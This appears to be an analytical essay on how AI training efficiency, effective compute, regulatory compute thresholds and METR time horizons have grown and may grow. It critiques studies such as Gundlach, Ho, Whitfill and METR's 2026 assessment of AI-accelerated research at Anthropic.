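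Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap with the regression at 6.5×, but this compares gains over different periods. The regression's 22,000× covers the years since 2014. Over eleven years, the rate of 2.83× per year that they take from Ho and colleagues would give about 93,000×, and the gap would be 28×. Better data could account for some of that gap.

Most of the 3,360× comes from extrapolation. At the 40 tokens per parameter that Gundlach and colleagues used, their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. They fitted the curves to little more than one order of magnitude of compute and extended them by nearly five. If the fit is right at 10¹⁶ FLOP but the true difference between the exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× per year. The top of that range exceeds the 22,000× they set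 out to explain.

The LSTM exponent is the least reliable part of the result. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Small experiments have also misled people before. The scaling law behind the advice that developers corrected in 2022 was wrong partly because it was fitted to small models. However, the Transformer exponent agrees with other measurements, and an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but its size at 10²² FLOP is quite uncertain.

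### Time or scale

The regression and the experiments differ about what drives efficiency, and past trends can't settle it. Suppose log compute has followed a straight line:

log C = c + b · t

If efficiency improves with time, because researchers keep finding better methods, then log A = g · t. If it improves with scale, because existing methods work better in larger models, then log A = s · log C, which equals s · c + s · b · t. Both are straight lines in t, and they have the same slope when s = g/b. If compute grows 5× per year and efficiency grows 3× per year, that value of s is 0.68. Data that lie exactly on the compute trend would fit both explanations equally well.

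People publish both small and large models every year, and Ho and colleagues used this variation to separate the effect of size from that of publication date. They acknowledge that the two effects are still hard to distinguish, because developers tended to introduce better methods and larger models together. They also tried formulas whose exponents could vary, including over time, so that efficiency gains could depend on scale. These formulas predicted the loss of held-out models almost as well as the preferred one, so the data don't rule them out.

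To estimate the Transformer's gain, Ho and colleagues multiplied the loss by the same factor for every Transformer. With exponents held constant, this forces the gain to be nearly the same at every scale. They estimated a gain of 6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 352× at about 10²² FLOP.

Comparing small and large models from the same year can also give biased estimates if the models don't use equally good methods, a problem Whitfill (2025) analyses in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If developers with the largest datasets use worse methods, the regression will underestimate the benefit of extra data and overestimate algorithmic progress over time. If they use better methods, both errors are reversed.

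Whitfill compared the regression's exponent for data, about 0.04, with the much larger exponents from experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. Because this exponent is in the denominator of the estimated rate of progress, Whitfill's preliminary conclusion is that the regression overstates the yearly rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of about nine. If that factor applied to the whole of Ho and colleagues' estimate, growth would fall from 2.7× to 1.1× per year. The 1.1× figure is probably too low, because the calculation is rough and concerns only the data term, but it shows how heavily the result depends on one exponent.

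### What happens if compute slows

The table starts from past growth of 5× per year in physical compute and 3× per year in measured efficiency, and shows how fast effective compute would grow if physical compute grew at a different rate.

| Growth in compute per year | Effective compute, if efficiency comes with time | Effective compute, if efficiency comes with scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 15× | 15× |
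| 2.5× | 7.5× | 4.7× |
| 1.5× | 4.5× | 2.0× |
| None | 3× | None |

If developers' spending stopped rising, cheaper chips would still increase their compute by roughly 1.5× per year. After five years of growth at that rate, the two forecasts of effective compute would differ by a factor of 60. A forecaster who adds the two slopes is using the assumption in the middle column, perhaps without realizing it.

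The truth probably lies between the columns, since someone had to invent the Transformer before its advantage could grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work. Efficiency rose 21,400× with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but it would have risen 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with a doubling time of about 13 months instead of 7. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the Transformer, so without another invention of that size, progress at constant compute would be much slower than that.

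*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which a better algorithm is useless without enough compute to exploit it:

Q = min(A, C) · C

If C is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles performance from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. If compute stopped growing, performance would stall at C² however good the research was. The same work states that Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the simple product A · C is wrong. That seems too strong for experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, though the results make a constant gain hard to defend.

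Adding the slopes can mislead even while compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern sparse Transformers whose compute grows 4.1× per year. The efficiency of these same models rises about 63% per year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× when measured against dense Transformers.

Multiplying 4.1 by 1.63 gives effective compute growth of 6.7× per year, measured in LSTM compute. On the LSTM's curve, 6.7 times more compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 12%. On the curve for a 2017-style Transformer, 4.1 times more compute gives the same 12% cut, because both calculations describe the same improvement. Applying 6.7× to the Transformer's curve gives a 16% cut, which is too large because it counts the Transformer's advantage twice.

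The question also matters for regulation. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit after five years would be as capable as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the agreement would need to restrict research as well. If most of the gain comes from scale, the limit on compute would by itself do more to restrain capabilities.

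Forethought does not conclude that future progress at constant compute must be slow, because methods that help only at large scales are easier to discover once researchers can run large experiments. Developers who stopped scaling at a much higher level of compute than today's might therefore find many methods that nobody can detect now, in which case past gains at constant compute would poorly predict theirs.

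### Estimates from newer models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a more direct approach to separating compute from methods. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and described the score as

capability = k · ln C + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training method and differ in size, so differences between their scores should reflect compute alone.

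The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 per year. Dividing the second by the first gives the yearly efficiency gain:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of 6× per year has a wide range, from 1× to 50×, mostly because k is so uncertain. Its value comes from three families of four models each, and it is in the denominator of an exponent. The first two Llama families imply gains of 5× and 4× per year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the last figure but had no good reason to exclude it.

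Their estimate of 6× is based on benchmark scores, which include the benefits of post-training. The earlier regression left those out, so the new figure does not correct its estimate of 2.7×. The new method assumes that k is the same for every training method and at every scale. If newer training methods make better use of extra compute, part of the rise in b is an effect of scale. They lacked the data to test this assumption.

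Estimates can also agree by accident while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that seem to confirm one another independently, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is from Ho and colleagues, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both concern the cost of training. The third is based on the falling prices of open models and concerns the cost of running them, which developers can reduce by training a small model to imitate a large one.

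Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Patel and Han (2026) varied the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They tested model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 on datasets ranging from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered dataset from 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, data accounted for most of the gains between 2019 and 2024. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the Transformer after 2017 brought only a small benefit. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review, Epoch AI also considers it possible that most of the measured gain comes from data quality, and warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of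 ten.

Gains from data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering a dataset helped when compute was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful, presumably because a large model can learn something even from poor text. Sparse models, by contrast, seem to help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues gave them a constant gain of 2×, but two other studies estimated gains that rise with compute, one putting the gain at 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at 10²⁰. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but if it does rise with compute, more than 88% of past progress depended on scale.

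Nobody has a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, which has probably contributed more than any other method in the past few years. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reinforce its success, so reinforcement learning may work badly on models below a certain size. Forethought thinks the method's benefits probably grow strongly with compute but found no conclusive evidence.

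### AI assistance at Anthropic

Efficiency could also grow faster because AI systems help with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on compute, staffing and model performance, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

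The clearest evidence is a change in how fast Anthropic's models improve. Globaia, which summarises METR's charts, reports that they gained about 15 points per year before October 2025 and about 29 per year since, on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled form of the capability score described above. The ratio of the two rates is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks.

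METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This fits the relatively small amounts of compute that McCandlish disclosed for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If METR is right, the combined progress from everything other than compute must have sped up by more than a factor of two. For example, if compute supplied half of the earlier progress and still supplies the same amount, the other half had to triple for the total to double.

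METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI assistance, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Other figures suggest that AI is doing a lot of the work. Anthropic tracks 378 kinds of task involved in making its models. According to Globaia, the share of work that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude had not fully automated any part of the work. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies each researcher's effective output has at least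 doubled, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if output has doubled, efficiency may not grow twice as fast, because researchers still need compute to test their ideas.

If efficiency gains came only from scale, they should have continued at the same rate while compute growth stayed the same. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore some evidence that research effort can raise efficiency independently of scale. It is not decisive, because Anthropic may have adopted a method that works especially well at the scale it had just reached.

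The new slope is also hard to extrapolate. Globaia cites writers at Scheme, who observe that METR's findings fit two futures. AI assistance may have raised the pace once, so that progress follows a steeper straight line, or each improvement may speed up the next, so that the line curves upwards. There is only about a year of data since the change, which is too little to tell which is happening.

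## Forecasts built on the compute line

Regulators want to know how many models a compute threshold will cover. Forecasting this requires both a compute trend and an estimate of how far other models lag behind the largest one. Many more people want to know what future models will be able to do, and forecasting that requires a compute trend and a rule for converting compute into ability.

### Counting models above a threshold

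Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from the cost of the biggest training cluster, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the year's other models would be distributed below that run as they were from 2010 to 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it drew each year's models at random from this distribution and counted those above the threshold.

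The median case continues past trends. Each year, training compute grows 4.6×, the number of notable models grows 18%, and the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows 11%. The other two cases change investment and both model counts.

| Case | Cost of largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP, start of 2027 | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP, 2030 |
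|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Some of these inputs are unreliable. A straight line fitted the yearly number of models from 2010 to 2024 better than an exponential by 12 points on the Bayesian information criterion, but when the data started in 2000, an exponential fitted better by the same margin. By the usual convention, both results count as very strong evidence.

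The median case also assumes slower growth than its description suggests. The cost of the largest cluster rises from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, or about 2.3× per year. Combined with Epoch AI's figures for better chips and longer runs, this means compute grows 3.4× per year, not 4.6×. Epoch AI had lowered the 2030 cost from $300 billion because training all the projected models would have needed too much electricity.

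The median forecast was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later, but nobody has published a recent count to compare with it. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has only two, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra bring the total to four. The true number is certainly higher, because most leading models since mid-2025 have no compute estimate.

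If Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP is the largest run so far, the models above 10²⁶ FLOP are those with more than a tenth of its compute. The forecast's median case has about seven models that close to the frontier in 2026 and slightly fewer in 2025. This would give a rough total of at most 14 by the start of 2027, about half the median forecast and not far above the conservative one. An undisclosed larger run would raise the total.

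### Why a fixed threshold fills up

Suppose the largest run grows by a factor r each year, and a smaller developer always uses a fraction f of its compute. The smaller developer crosses any fixed threshold later than the leader by

log(1/f) / log r years

If developers' compute grows 4.6× per year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute crosses a fixed threshold 1.5 years after the leader, one with a hundredth 3.0 years after, and one with a thousandth 4.5 years after. The threshold falls another 0.66 orders of magnitude below the frontier each year. Most models are well below the frontier, so more of them cross the threshold each year than the year before.

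In the median case, about 20 models cross 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, 50 in 2027 and nearly 80 a year after that. The count triples in 2026, but its growth slows to 1.7× per year by the end of the decade because the number of crossings can't exceed the number of models released.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research centre GovAI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's list had 33 such models in mid-2025, so the number would have to grow 1.4× to 1.9× per year to reach that range.

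Regulators could keep the number of covered models manageable by raising the compute threshold as frontier models use more compute. However, better algorithms and cheaper chips also reduce the cost of reaching a given capability, by a factor of about 1,000 in five years according to *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS. A rising threshold would therefore exempt models more capable than the ones it was introduced to cover.

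CNAS also projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest models would use 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute and a million times its effective compute. The training compute projection is still plausible, since growth of 3× to 5× per year from Astra would reach that level between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The effective compute projection is harder to interpret, since it doesn't correspond to any particular task a model could do.

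### From compute to time horizon

METR's time horizon is a more concrete quantity to forecast. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3× per year.

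A model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do a professional's job for a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people. The human completion times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the code.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute growth slowed. Their model has two equations. The first makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A:

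Y = F(A · C)

The second describes how research improves efficiency. Let E be the compute that a developer spends on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The constant λ measures how much experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so after a while

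growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

Here growth means growth in the logarithm. If experiments and training runs each take a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ was constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth.

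The model uses a γ of 0.454 and a cited estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If research compute grew 5× per year, horizons would therefore lengthen 4.2× per year. Halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale, from 5× to 2.2× per year, would halve horizon growth on the same scale, to 2.0× per year. In this model, compute contributes about equally through larger training runs and through the experiments that produce better algorithms.

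### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share a training method but differ in compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

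A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest model short of data. Replacing actual compute with the minimum needed for the same loss raised the explained variation to 95%.

This reasonably supports the first equation, although it covers only two families and some of the levelling off remained. It doesn't test the second equation, because the training method stays fixed within each family. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would pass the same test.

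### Delays if spending slows

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as The Information reported them, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. OpenAI's models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

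More distant milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate of time horizons halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2031 arrives three years late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon and needs more growth to reach the same milestone.

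The delays also depend on γ staying constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, which the levelling off suggests may happen, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

### Whether compute limits research

The most important assumption is that experimental compute, not labour, determines how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and make their forecast conditional on no such singularity occurring.

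An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× per year, and with that rate held fixed, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is this small only because the labour in the calculation is human and grows slowly. If AI systems made the effective research workforce grow 5× per year, halving compute growth from 5× to 2.2× would reduce horizon growth by only 14% in the same equation.

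The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Time horizons are a poor guide to this milestone, in the group's view, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to it. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2×, assumed that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20×. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19:

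log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of spring 2028. This is another log-linear extrapolation, and its starting point is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4×, while a METR study found as little as 1.04×, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04× would take 44 months and move the date to early 2030. The group found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, but the same people guessed the parameters for all three and admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

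The best evidence against the compute-only assumption is METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, mostly thanks to AI assistance. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out strong versions of the view that compute is the bottleneck, because labour sped up while compute growth did not. He still thinks compute could become the limit later, and that some algorithms may emerge only at larger scales. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration causes the next, leads to superintelligence within a year.

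Davidson's reading seems better supported. A doubling at one company contradicts an equation in which labour has no effect, but it fits the version in the appendix, where labour and compute both matter. The doubling can't show how far labour could keep substituting for compute.

### Capability since reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points per year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fits a single line to training compute from 2020 onward, with growth of 5× per year.

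A forecaster in September 2024 who expected 6 points from each year of 5× compute growth would have predicted a rise of 13 points by November 2026. The actual rise was about 30 points, or 14 per year. At the earlier ratio of points to compute growth, compute would have had to grow 43× per year to produce that rise. The comparison is imperfect because developers focused on reasoning models after 2024, which probably slowed the improvement of other models. But other measures also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of this in three of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fit them best.

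The same compute trend accompanied two quite different rates of progress. Developers had found a more productive way to use compute, and a forecaster could not have predicted from the compute data when that would happen or how much it would help.

Calling the change a jump in effective compute doesn't make it predictable. For example, the AI Futures Project converts the logarithm of effective compute into ECI points at a rate set to match current scores, so it attributes any unexplained rise to better algorithms.

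Compute may still explain some individual jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates from Anthropic's total compute supply that Claude Mythos Preview, which scored unusually well in April 2026, used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be close to Epoch AI's trend for the largest models but could be well above Anthropic's own trend. If it is well above Anthropic's trend, later Claude models might improve more slowly.

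### The 2025 forecasts in late 2026

Whitfill and colleagues projected a slowdown beginning around 2028, so nobody can check that forecast yet. But horizon growth has sped up, which already casts doubt on their claim that horizons grow in proportion to compute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

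*METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of compute spending. It hasn't slowed yet. In November, METR published new measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing 10× per year.

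GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 3.6 hours on the revised tasks. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached 8 to 13 hours by Astra's release. Astra's actual horizon was about 40 hours, three to five times longer. If the next two doublings also take 3.6 months each, models will reach a one-month horizon in 2027, two years before the date Whitfill and colleagues got by extending the old trend.

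Under the proportional rule, going from 3.3× to 10× per year requires compute growth to almost double on a logarithmic scale, for example from 5× to 23× per year. OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so even with cheaper chips, its research compute grew less than 3×. Either γ rose when developers began training models to reason, which would contradict the first equation, or something other than compute improved the algorithms, which would contradict the second.

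Measurement problems probably don't explain the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which would have made growth look too fast while horizons were in that range. But the best models had passed that range by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Growth from one hour to 40 over the next 19 months also works out to a doubling every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

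The horizons themselves are less certain. In the same analysis, a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

Even time-horizon forecasts that allowed for some acceleration were too low. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Astra reached roughly 40 hours by autumn. Over the same period, forecasts of the largest training run were too high. Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.6× per year, extrapolated from Grok-3, gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, five times the estimate for Astra.

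In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events overall were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. But after METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) considered AI research to be several months ahead of the scenario in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The gains are largest on tasks where a program can check the answer. METR's November report included tasks that need more judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.
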